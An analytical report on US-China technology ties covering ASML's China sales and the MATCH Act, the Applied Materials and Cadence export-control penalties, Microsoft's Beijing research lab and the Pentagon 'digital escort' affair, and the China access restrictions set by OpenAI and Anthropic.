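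ASML instead says it had "underserved" China before 2022 and then worked through a large backlog of orders, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. Both explanations are probably partly right. China still accounted for 47% of system sales in the third quarter of 2024 and 42% a year later, ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* reports. Sales should have fallen sharply in 2024 if Chinese companies had only been rushing to buy machines that were about to be restricted. Most of these machines were older models that remained legal to sell, but buyers who had seen the rules tighten repeatedly had good reason to stock up on equipment that might be restricted next.

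ASML has underestimated Chinese demand in its forecasts. In July 2025 it expected China to provide around a quarter of that year's revenue, according to Caixin Global, but it later reported in its annual report, *Financial performance*, that DUV sales there had been stronger than expected. In October 2025 the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025)). In January 2026 ASML forecast that China would provide about 20% of that year's revenue, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*.

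That forecast implies that sales to China will fall much less in euros than as a share of ASML's total sales. ASML expected total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion at the time, so 20% would have been about €7.3 billion. By October it expected €44 billion to €45 billion, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If China still accounts for 20%, sales there will be about €8.9 billion, only 13% below the €10.2 billion of 2024. China's share has fallen mainly because the AI boom has increased sales elsewhere.

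### ASML's case against tighter rules

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2023 that China would eventually develop its own machines if it could not buy them. Fouquet told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in 2024 that Western industries, including carmakers, need the simpler chips that Chinese factories make with older machines. Later that year, he said the campaign for restrictions was becoming more economically motivated and harder to justify on security grounds.

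The argument about simpler chips is sound but incomplete, because the same immersion machine can make chips for cars or for AI. A rule that exempts ordinary production therefore has to rely on the buyer's assurances or factory inspections.

Wennink's prediction, which resembles Nvidia's argument about Huawei, has become less persuasive since Fouquet dismissed Chinese lithography companies as a competitive threat in October 2026. Fouquet said their progress was not significant and they lacked motivation (Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026)). He had reason to reassure investors, and heise describes gradual progress by Chinese companies. But if he is right, China has no good substitute for ASML's machines, and restrictions would limit its chip production for years. His remark about motivation supports part of ASML's case, since Chinese toolmakers would have more reason to invest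 if their customers could no longer buy from ASML.

ASML could also replace some of the lost sales. Its customers expect shortages to last until at least 2028, according to 金融界, and the company thinks its planned capacity increase of about 30% for immersion and standard EUV machines in 2027 will not be enough. It may therefore be able to sell other customers the immersion machines it cannot sell to SMIC. Older models would be harder to sell elsewhere, because ASML reported weak demand for them outside China in 2025.

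### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, the third of the chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the US defence bill, would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking equipment from foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their export controls with US rules. If they did not, the US could apply its rules directly to the foreign equipment, since much of it contains American technology. ASML, for example, makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

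If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026 and the 150 days begin then, the deadline will fall around the end of May 2027. At €8.9 billion a year, ASML would sell about €3.7 billion of equipment and services to China in that time. Chinese customers would want to buy more, as they did in 2023, but ASML has little spare capacity.

An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have barred ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. This would have put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, most of what ASML expects to earn there in 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Negotiators later softened the servicing clause. Faisal reports that companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban.

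Servicing brings in much less money than new machines. In 2024 ASML earned about €10.2 billion in China, including about €8.9 billion from system sales, leaving roughly €1.3 billion from servicing and upgrades. But the clause would affect machines that Chinese factories already own. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts, so a factory that lost ASML's support would gradually produce fewer usable chips. A licence requirement lets Washington allow maintenance at factories that make simple chips and refuse it at SMIC's most advanced ones. Washington could also refuse every request, which would give the softer clause the same effect as the ban.

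The Dutch government has led opposition to the bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The government objected on grounds of both sovereignty and economic risk, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December.

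Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). He still expected enough political support for further limits on China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said a week earlier that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

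### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Applied Materials is an American company, so US export controls apply to it directly. On 11 February 2026, BIS (2026) announced that the company and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million for illegally exporting ion implanters to SMIC. The penalty was the second-highest BIS had ever imposed.

According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company had shipped the core of each implanter directly to SMIC from its factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese customers, its trade staff began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would build part of each machine and send it with the remaining parts to South Korea, where workers would finish and test it, then ship it to China.

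On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials in an "is informed" letter that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with this kind of equipment. The next day, a managing director told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials sent SMIC about $118.5 million of equipment for 54 implanters through Korea without a licence. Two further attempts, in November 2020 and July 2022, brought the total to 56 violations and $126.3 million.

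The company's trade staff believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products outside US control, but that test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. Freifeld and Ward of Reuters reported that BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their related investigations. The company's licence applications partly support this account. It applied to BIS for more than 100 licences for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, which a firm trying to hide the relationship would be unlikely to do.

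Still, revenue clearly influenced how hard the staff looked for a legal route. The company used the process only for SMIC and continued to ship the same equipment to other customers from Gloucester. It estimated in internal documents that it would lose $112 million to $150 million a year if it could no longer sell SMIC implanters, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. In January 2021 a manager warned that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". The company relied on its own reading of the law while its licence applications were pending, although it could have asked BIS whether the Korean work made any difference.

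The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. BIS also ordered two audits and imposed a three-year export ban, which it suspended on the condition that the company pay the penalty and complete the audits. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

### Cadence and the military university

Cadence sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which the country's Central Military Commission commands. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American components in the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over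 $140 Million*.

The sales went through an account called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for the university. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 transactions worth $45.3 million between September 2015 and September 2020. That total includes about $9.9 million worth of equipment and related software that Cadence lent to the customer.

Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew they were dealing with the university. Cadence's export control officer told them about the listing on the day it took effect. Three months later, the head of sales in China warned colleagues to use the name CSCC in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed hardware on the university's campus, which one of them called a "military based campus". The customer's registered address, 54 Beiya Road,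 did not exist, but the university had a building at 54 Deya Road.

Managers outside China knew less but had strong clues. In August 2016 Cadence's vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer. The US government had cited that supercomputer programme as its reason for listing the university. When he mentioned the link again in 2017, a senior vice-president replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." In April 2020 a credit manager noted that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC after that exchange.

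Cadence's American lawyers stopped the sales in September 2020, after new rules on military customers led them to check more thoroughly. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared some staff with CSCC. It transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021 and stopped dealing with it in March, shortly before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List too.

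In *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick question whether the parent company deserved a criminal conviction. They point out that the authorities did not accuse any employee of the American parent of wilfully breaking the law, and that staff in China hid the customer's identity from compliance officers. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's acts unless the subsidiary acted as its agent, and the plea documents contain little explanation of why that was true here. This legal objection is reasonable, but it puts too much weight on deception in China as the explanation for what went wrong. The emails about TianHe would have prompted questions if anyone had passed them to the compliance team. Cadence had only one export control officer at the time, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement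 Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*.

### When the Cadence sales would have paid

Cadence's figures make it possible to apply the deterrence condition, under which an illegal sale is unprofitable if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the profit. The penalty had three parts:

| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5m |
| Forfeiture of the proceeds | $45.3m |
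| Civil penalty to BIS | $95.3m |
| Credits for payments to the other agency | −$72.5m |
| Net total | $140.6m |

The sales would have been profitable on average if the chance of detection was below:

**Break-even probability = profit ÷ penalty = (margin × $45.3 million) ÷ $140.6 million**

The margin is an assumption, because Cadence has not published its profit on this account. Cadence's company-wide gross margin is above 85%, but this customer bought or borrowed mostly hardware, which costs more to supply than software, so 70% is a reasonable middle estimate. The calculation also treats the lent equipment as sold, which overstates the profit.

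Cadence also received most of the money years before it paid the penalty. If the average gap was six years and the company could earn 8% a year on its money, the penalty was equivalent to only about $88.6 million at the time of the sales.

| Assumed margin | Profit | Break-even probability | Allowing for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $22.7m | 16% | 26% |
| 70% | $31.7m | 23% | 36% |
| 90% | $40.8m | 29% | 46% |

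At a 70% margin, and allowing for the delay, Cadence could have expected to profit from the sales if it thought the authorities had less than about a 36% chance of catching it. The agencies weakened the deterrent by crediting each other's fines. Without those credits, the penalty would have been $213.1 million and the break-even probability would have fallen to 24%.

The calculation leaves out legal costs, the felony conviction and the risk of losing export rights. Those could easily outweigh the fine. Cadence's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2024, so a year without sales to China would have cost it more than $500 million. Managers who considered these risks carefully would probably have refused the business.

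But the employees who made the sales earned commissions for meeting quotas, while Cadence's shareholders paid the penalty. Cadence dismissed some of those involved, but Duffy and colleagues found no public record of charges against them. Higher corporate fines would do little to deter such employees unless the company responded by changing how it paid and supervised them. For example, it could withhold commissions on sales to customers whose identity it had not confirmed.

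For Applied Materials, future orders from SMIC mattered more than the profit on the completed shipments. At the company's fiscal 2022 gross margin of about 47%, those shipments would have earned about $56 million in gross profit, far less than the $252.5 million penalty. But if the $1 billion a year it feared losing was revenue, all of SMIC's business was worth about $470 million a year in gross profit. A manager who expected to lose SMIC permanently by refusing to ship could have judged the shipments worthwhile even if the maximum fine was certain. The suspended export ban is the stronger deterrent, because activating it would threaten the company's business worldwide.

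### When the seller's home state is an ally

The United States writes the export rules for Applied Materials and Cadence and bears much of the cost when they lose sales. It can weigh that cost against the security it expects to gain, or give up a rule in exchange for something else. In May 2025 BIS required licences for exports of some design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, after the United States and China had reached a trade truce. Cadence could lose part of its Chinese market and regain it within weeks because of US government decisions.

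When an American rule restricts ASML's exports, much of the cost falls on the Netherlands. The Dutch government therefore has its own reasons to resist, and ASML can leave much of the lobbying to ministers. They can also argue that a sovereign state should decide what its firms export, an objection a company cannot make for itself. This makes it harder to tell how much ASML's revenue influences Dutch policy. The Netherlands introduced several rounds of controls between 2023 and 2025 that reduced ASML's sales, so it is not simply defending them. However, it acted under sustained American pressure, so these controls are weak evidence of what it would have done alone.

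Buyers can also keep buying tools while allies negotiate. The United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, but the Dutch rules took effect only in September 2023, and China's share of ASML's sales rose steeply in the meantime. The MATCH Act's deadline would shorten such delays but could make allies less willing to cooperate on later controls. China could also retaliate against ASML for complying, as it has against other foreign companies.

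American toolmakers are better off commercially when export controls also apply to their foreign competitors. Applied Materials feared that SMIC would switch permanently to foreign suppliers, and it would have had less reason to fear this if those suppliers had faced the same restrictions. American companies that oppose controls in general may therefore support extending them to ASML and Tokyo Electron once their own sales are restricted.

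## Microsoft's research lab, cloud and engineers in China

China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, but only about 1.5% of Microsoft's. Feng's *Microsoft has limited exposure to China, but US lawmakers still raise questions* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the 1.5% figure to a House committee that June. Reuters was still citing it in August 2026. That share is about $3.7 billion of Microsoft's $245 billion in fiscal 2024 revenue. Microsoft still has a research laboratory in Beijing and many engineers in China, so its case helps show whether ties to a rival state can last for reasons other than sales.

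Microsoft's Chinese sales are small partly because the government prefers domestic software. Reuters reviewed six official guides to buying computer systems, published between December 2023 and May 2026, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth listed a special government edition of Windows but attached extra requirements. Microsoft considered leaving the country in 2023 because some executives saw too much political risk for too little return. According to people familiar with the matter, it stayed because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies abroad and wanted to keep its access to Chinese engineers.

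Microsoft depends on China more for engineers than for revenue. Its Asia-Pacific R&D Group employed roughly 7,000 engineers in 2024, most of them in China, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Offering Relocation Out Of China For AI, Cloud Engineers*. Microsoft had about 81,000 people in product research and development worldwide that year. The group's engineers in China made up about 4.3% to 8.6% of that total, depending on whether just over half or nearly all of the group worked there, which is several times China's share of Microsoft's revenue.

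### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened the Beijing lab in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born computer scientist. Harry Shum, who later became head of AI at Microsoft, built his reputation by helping to set it up, according to Caixin Global (2019). Published figures for the lab's size range from about 200 to 800 people, probably because some count only permanent researchers. In the late 2010s, Microsoft said the lab had more than 200 researchers and over 300 visiting scholars and students.

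The lab's best-known result is ResNet, a 2015 neural network design by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun. A neural network processes an image through a series of layers. Very deep networks were hard to train, although more layers should allow a network to recognise more complicated patterns. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the team's ordinary 34-layer network made more errors (28.5%) than its 18-layer one (27.9%).

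The researchers solved this by adding shortcuts. Each small group of layers receives an input *x* and learns only a correction to it, *F(x)*:

**output = x + F(x)**

If a group's changes wouldn't help, *F(x)* can shrink towards zero and the input passes through almost unchanged. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error rate fell to 25.0%. The team then trained networks with up to 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Large language models in 2026 still use the same kind of shortcut.

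Microsoft published the method, so companies everywhere could use it. Most of its inventors went to Chinese companies. Sun and Zhang joined Megvii, a Beijing company known for facial recognition, and Ren co-founded Momenta, which develops self-driving systems. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's AI lab in the United States. Other former staff of the Beijing lab include Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and, according to the Reuters report, senior leaders at DeepSeek and SenseTime.

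### The debate over closing the lab

By 2023 some of the lab's researchers thought its location was a risk. In June that year the Financial Times article *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada* reported that the company planned to move top AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. Two researchers said in the article that they had turned down approaches from Chinese internet companies and were applying for Canadian visas. Microsoft called the reported number of people inaccurate and denied that there was a "Vancouver Plan", but confirmed that it was setting up a lab in Vancouver with some staff from China.

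*Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024), a New York Times article, reported that Microsoft also restricted politically sensitive work by the Beijing staff and barred them from studying quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. The article described the Vancouver lab as a backup in case more researchers had to leave China.

Accounts differ on how close Microsoft came to closing the lab. Four people told the New York Times that the idea had come up but that Microsoft's leaders wanted to keep the lab in China. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, said there had been "no discussion or advocacy" to close it. Two people later told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing the lab but decided to relocate some top researchers instead. Lee's denial is hard to reconcile with either account, unless he meant only that there had been no formal proposal.

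Most of the cuts since then have been outside the research lab:

| Date | Part of the business | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Engineers, many in cloud computing | About 1,000 offered transfers abroad; about a third accepted |
| March 2025 | AI lab in Shanghai | Closed |
| April 2025 | Wicresoft, a joint venture | Operations in China to end; about 2,000 layoffs |
| June 2026 | Azure, Microsoft's cloud unit | 200 to 400 jobs cut in Beijing and Shanghai |

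The number of transfer offers comes from Reuters' sources. Reports in May 2024 put it at 700 to 800, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions*. The research firm Trivium China (2025) cites the closure of the Shanghai lab as one sign that Microsoft was quietly tightening its compliance with US sanctions. That lab mainly helped other companies develop products and was separate from Microsoft Research Asia's Shanghai office. The report of layoffs at Wicresoft comes from Reuters' *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*, which cites the Chinese magazine Caijing. Most of the laid-off workers provided customer support.

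The 2026 cuts followed tighter data rules in both countries, and Microsoft offered some of the staff a move to Canada. Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, reports that the cuts did not affect several other engineering units, including AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou.

The research lab is still open but less centred on Beijing. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page lists staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. The Singapore site completed its first year in 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026). On 1 October 2026, Stiffler reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee, who had publicly defended the Beijing lab, is leaving Microsoft.

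Microsoft also replaced the head of the wider Asia-Pacific R&D Group in September. Wang Yongdong retired and Zhang Qi, who runs one of its main engineering organisations in Asia, took over, according to Sina Finance's *微软公司任命张祺为微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026). The appointment suggests that Microsoft does not plan to wind the group down soon.

### Other American labs in China

IBM and Amazon pulled back further. IBM opened a research lab in Beijing in 1995 and closed it around the start of 2021. In August 2024 it shut its remaining research and development units in China, which employed more than 1,000 people. IBM's sales in China had fallen by nearly 20% in 2023, so the closures fit the simple explanation that companies keep research where they have customers.

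Amazon's cloud division opened an AI lab in Shanghai in 2018 and closed it in July 2025. One of the lab's scientists, Wang Minjie, blamed tensions between the United States and China in a post on the Chinese social network WeChat. He also said that software from the lab had brought Amazon nearly $1 billion in sales. Amazon was cutting cloud jobs in several places at the time and did not give a political reason. If Wang's figure is roughly right, Amazon closed a lab that was valuable to its business worldwide.

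American companies therefore had options other than the one Microsoft chose. Microsoft had more to lose than Amazon because its lab was larger and it had recruited through the lab for two decades, but three companies are too few to show why their choices differed.

### Who gains from joint research

According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, the number of AI publications written jointly by researchers in the United States and China roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. In 2021 it was about 2.5 times the number for Britain and China, the next largest pair. But it grew only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021.

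AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, analysed more than 5 million AI papers and 350,000 scientists. They compared papers by American and Chinese co-authors with similar papers that had authors from only one of the two countries. The joint papers received more citations throughout the period since 2000, but were a small part of each country's output. The study also found that most AI scientists who moved to either country came from the other.

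Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't fully correct for how scientists choose their partners. Strong researchers attract good collaborators abroad more easily, and their papers might have been widely cited anyway. Citations also don't show which country uses an idea. Even if both countries gain equally, the balance between them can change. If one country has a research capability of 100 and the other 60, a joint project that adds 10 to each raises the weaker country from 60% to 64% of the stronger one's level. A scientist would count that as progress for both, but a defence official in the stronger one might count it as a loss.

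These studies also have trouble classifying papers from labs like Microsoft's. A paper written entirely in the Beijing lab counts as Chinese if a database assigns papers to countries by the authors' addresses, and as American if it uses the employer's headquarters. Neither method counts the paper as collaboration, although an American company paid Chinese researchers to write it. Nvidia's revenue figures raise the same problem.

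### Cloud services inside and outside China

Chinese law has restricted foreign ownership of public cloud services, so Microsoft licenses its Azure technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, instead of running the service itself. Since 2014 a 21Vianet subsidiary has run the service from data centres in China, signed the contracts and billed the customers.

The Chinese service is physically separate from the rest of Azure and has its own user accounts, so a company that uses Azure in both Shanghai and Frankfurt needs an account for each. Microsoft says that 21Vianet controls access to customer data and that Microsoft's engineers need 21Vianet's permission and supervision to work on problems involving that data.

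This separation limits the damage that a hacker or a Chinese government order could do to customers elsewhere. Someone who took over the systems in Shanghai would not automatically reach data in Frankfurt. It protects customers who store data in China much less, because 21Vianet must obey Chinese law. It also does not determine where Microsoft's engineers work, so a programmer in Beijing can write or maintain software for the global service, which 21Vianet does not help run.

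Much of Microsoft's business with Chinese companies takes place outside this arrangement. ByteDance and the fashion retailer Shein use Azure to manage data for their foreign operations in line with local rules. According to Reuters' sources, such work was Microsoft's largest business linked to China by the mid-2020s, though still a small part of the company's overall business. Microsoft also sells Chinese corporate customers access to Western AI models, including those of OpenAI, which does not serve China directly.

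In July 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that TikTok had been paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models. That was almost a quarter of what Microsoft was earning from selling access to the models, but over a year it would come to about $240 million, or about 0.1% of Microsoft's total revenue. It is unclear whether the 1.5% figure includes revenue from Chinese-owned customers like TikTok, since their subsidiaries abroad may pay the bills.

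This business may not last. Analysts told Reuters that it depends on suppliers such as OpenAI, and that Chinese customers can increasingly use cheaper domestic models. The US rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, could also require Microsoft to get licences to provide large amounts of computing power to companies such as ByteDance.

### The "digital escort" affair

The most serious known security problem in Microsoft's ties with China came from its work for the US government. The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft relies on engineers around the world to maintain its cloud. About a decade ago it began hiring "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who acted on behalf of foreign engineers. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that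 some of those engineers were in China.

The foreign engineer could not enter the sensitive system directly. The engineer described a job, such as repairing a fault or changing a security setting, and supplied the commands, which the escort copied into the government's system. This formally kept foreign staff out, but it protected the data only if the escort could recognise a harmful command, and many lacked the expertise to do so. Microsoft needed the engineers because they knew more about the systems than the escorts did, but this also meant the escorts could not supervise them properly.

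ProPublica did not show that any engineer in China had misused the arrangement. But misuse could be hard to find, because a harmful change might look like ordinary maintenance.

Microsoft responded within days. On 18 July its communications chief, Frank Shaw, said that engineers in China would no longer provide technical support for the Pentagon's cloud, according to Windows Central. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote the same day that foreign engineers should "NEVER" be allowed to maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. Shaw's promise covered only staff in China, and Microsoft would not say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts. The company confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in a separate cloud for other government customers.

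In August the Pentagon formally warned Microsoft, opened an investigation and ordered an audit. In September it banned suppliers from using staff in China on its computer systems, and required them to keep detailed records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. Qualified people can use these records to check work that the escort could not judge at the time, but they may find a harmful change only after it has done damage. Congress wrote a ban on staff in China into the defence bill that Trump signed in December 2025.

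Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. The security plan it submitted mentioned escorted access but not its operations in China or any foreign engineers, according to a copy obtained by ProPublica. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds that the plan did not mention that some escorts were outside contractors (FDD, 2025). These omissions make Microsoft's defence weak. Still, the company had not kept the idea of escorts secret. Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department* recounts that a reporter found patents on it by searching for "Microsoft" and "escort". Pentagon officials also approved a vague plan without establishing who would instruct the escorts.

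This arrangement helped Microsoft win cloud contracts worth billions of dollars from the US government while using a global workforce it already had. A company with no Chinese customers could have done the same, so Chinese sales do not explain the arrangement.

Microsoft has since also limited what it tells some Chinese security companies about flaws in its software. It runs a programme that gives selected security companies early notice of flaws so that they can protect their customers. After hackers linked to China exploited flaws in its SharePoint software in July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether the details had leaked from the programme. That August it stopped giving some Chinese participants sample code that demonstrates a flaw. Chinese law requires companies to report such flaws to the government.

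### Microsoft's case for staying

Talent is Microsoft's strongest reason for remaining in China. The ResNet work shows how good the Beijing researchers were, and Microsoft could not easily move such people elsewhere. About two-thirds of the engineers who received transfer offers in 2024 declined them. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research near their families.

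Smith gave Congress different reasons in June 2024. He said Microsoft's data centres in China let American and other multinational companies keep their trade secrets on trusted technology, and that Microsoft needed to learn from research in the rest of the world. The first reason is plausible, since a carmaker with a factory in China has to store some data there and may prefer familiar software. But people familiar with the 2023 decision gave Reuters a different, commercial reason, Microsoft's business with Chinese companies operating abroad, which would have been harder to defend before a committee worried about China.

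The value of watching Chinese research is harder to judge. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish detailed papers and release their models, so Microsoft can follow much of their work from anywhere. Staff in Beijing can also learn what the papers leave out, such as which methods failed and which young researchers are worth hiring. Microsoft's limits on their work and US export controls on their access to advanced chips and AI models reduce this benefit, because researchers who cannot use the best tools will probably learn less from colleagues who can.

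### The critics' case

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that Microsoft trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and passed on knowledge that strengthened China's military and surveillance. It says the lab trained thousands of scientists and engineers, which is plausible because the lab hosted hundreds of students and visitors at a time for many years.

Some evidence also links Microsoft's work in China to the military. In 2016 Microsoft set up a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that specialises in defence and security products. The venture worked on the government edition of Windows. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that researchers at the Beijing lab had written three AI papers with authors affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology, the military university to which Cadence illegally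 sold design software. The papers were public, and joint authorship does not show that the work had a military use. But the US government had already put the university on the Entity List, so Microsoft had good reason to avoid the collaboration. By 2024 the company had barred its researchers from working with people at universities affiliated with China's military.

The evidence on surveillance is more mixed. Megvii, which supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, trained its facial recognition software on a Microsoft database, according to The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone could download the database, so Megvii did not need Microsoft's lab in China to get it. The two ResNet authors who joined Megvii are better evidence that the lab mattered, because the company gained their skills as well as their published results.

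Critics also point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. At the June 2024 hearing, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT*, Smith said Microsoft did not comply with the law. He argued that China does not enforce every law it passes, and said he had personally refused some requests. National Review's *Microsoft Claims It Is Exempt from China’s National Intelligence Law* compared this answer to those of Huawei and TikTok. Smith's refusals may protect Microsoft from demands made openly, but they help less if an intelligence officer approaches an engineer in Beijing, who has to live under the law and may be unable to tell the company about it.

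Closing the lab would not undo most of what critics object to, because its former staff already work for Chinese companies. If a lab with 200 researchers closed and a third of them moved abroad, the rate at which Microsoft's engineers accepted transfers in 2024, about 67 would leave China and 133 would stay. More might leave if they would otherwise lose their jobs, but Chinese employers would probably hire most of those who stayed. The long-term effect could be different because the lab would no longer train new students. Chinese universities and companies can now do much of that training, so a closure in 2026 would set China back less than one in 2010 would have. Microsoft would also lose a source of researchers.

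## Model developers: Anthropic and OpenAI leave China, MiniMax sells abroad

Microsoft sells Chinese companies access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI itself does not serve China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not serve China either, and it also refuses Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

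### OpenAI's block on access from China

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government blocks it there. Chinese developers could still use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other companies' software connect to them. In June 2024 OpenAI told these developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese model developers quickly offered free credits to customers who switched to their models.

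OpenAI probably lost little business to the block that it could otherwise have kept. Since August 2023, China has required companies to register AI services offered to the public with its regulators, which had not approved any American chatbot by the time of the block. OpenAI also blocked users by location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could remain a customer.

Microsoft said at the time that its sales of OpenAI's models to Chinese customers had not changed. Chinese media reported that Microsoft stopped serving individuals in China that October but kept corporate customers. These sales were worth far more than a few developers' accounts, since TikTok alone was paying nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models.

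According to RTÉ, some individuals in China get around the block by reaching ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. People can also run the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025, which don't require an account.

### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic went further on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) denies access to any company controlled through its ownership from a country where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the company operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

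ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary clearly fails the test. The joint venture that has run TikTok in the United States since January 2026 passes the 50% part, because ByteDance owns just under 20% of it. Longer ownership chains are harder to judge. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of an Indonesian retailer, multiplying the stakes gives 36%, but the Chinese company can control both businesses. Anthropic did not say how to calculate ownership in such cases, though its emphasis on control suggests that it would bar the retailer. The US Treasury, which applies a similar threshold to companies under sanctions, would count such a chain as majority ownership.

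Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even through their foreign subsidiaries. It also argued that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models and then compete with American and allied firms.

### What the ban cost

Anthropic blocked sales to Chinese firms to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology, an executive told the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars". Anthropic has not published a calculation for either figure.

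Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's article on its share prospectus, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). If the ban cost $200 million a year, that was about 4.4% of revenue in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was about $127 million a day, so the same sum was less than two days' revenue.

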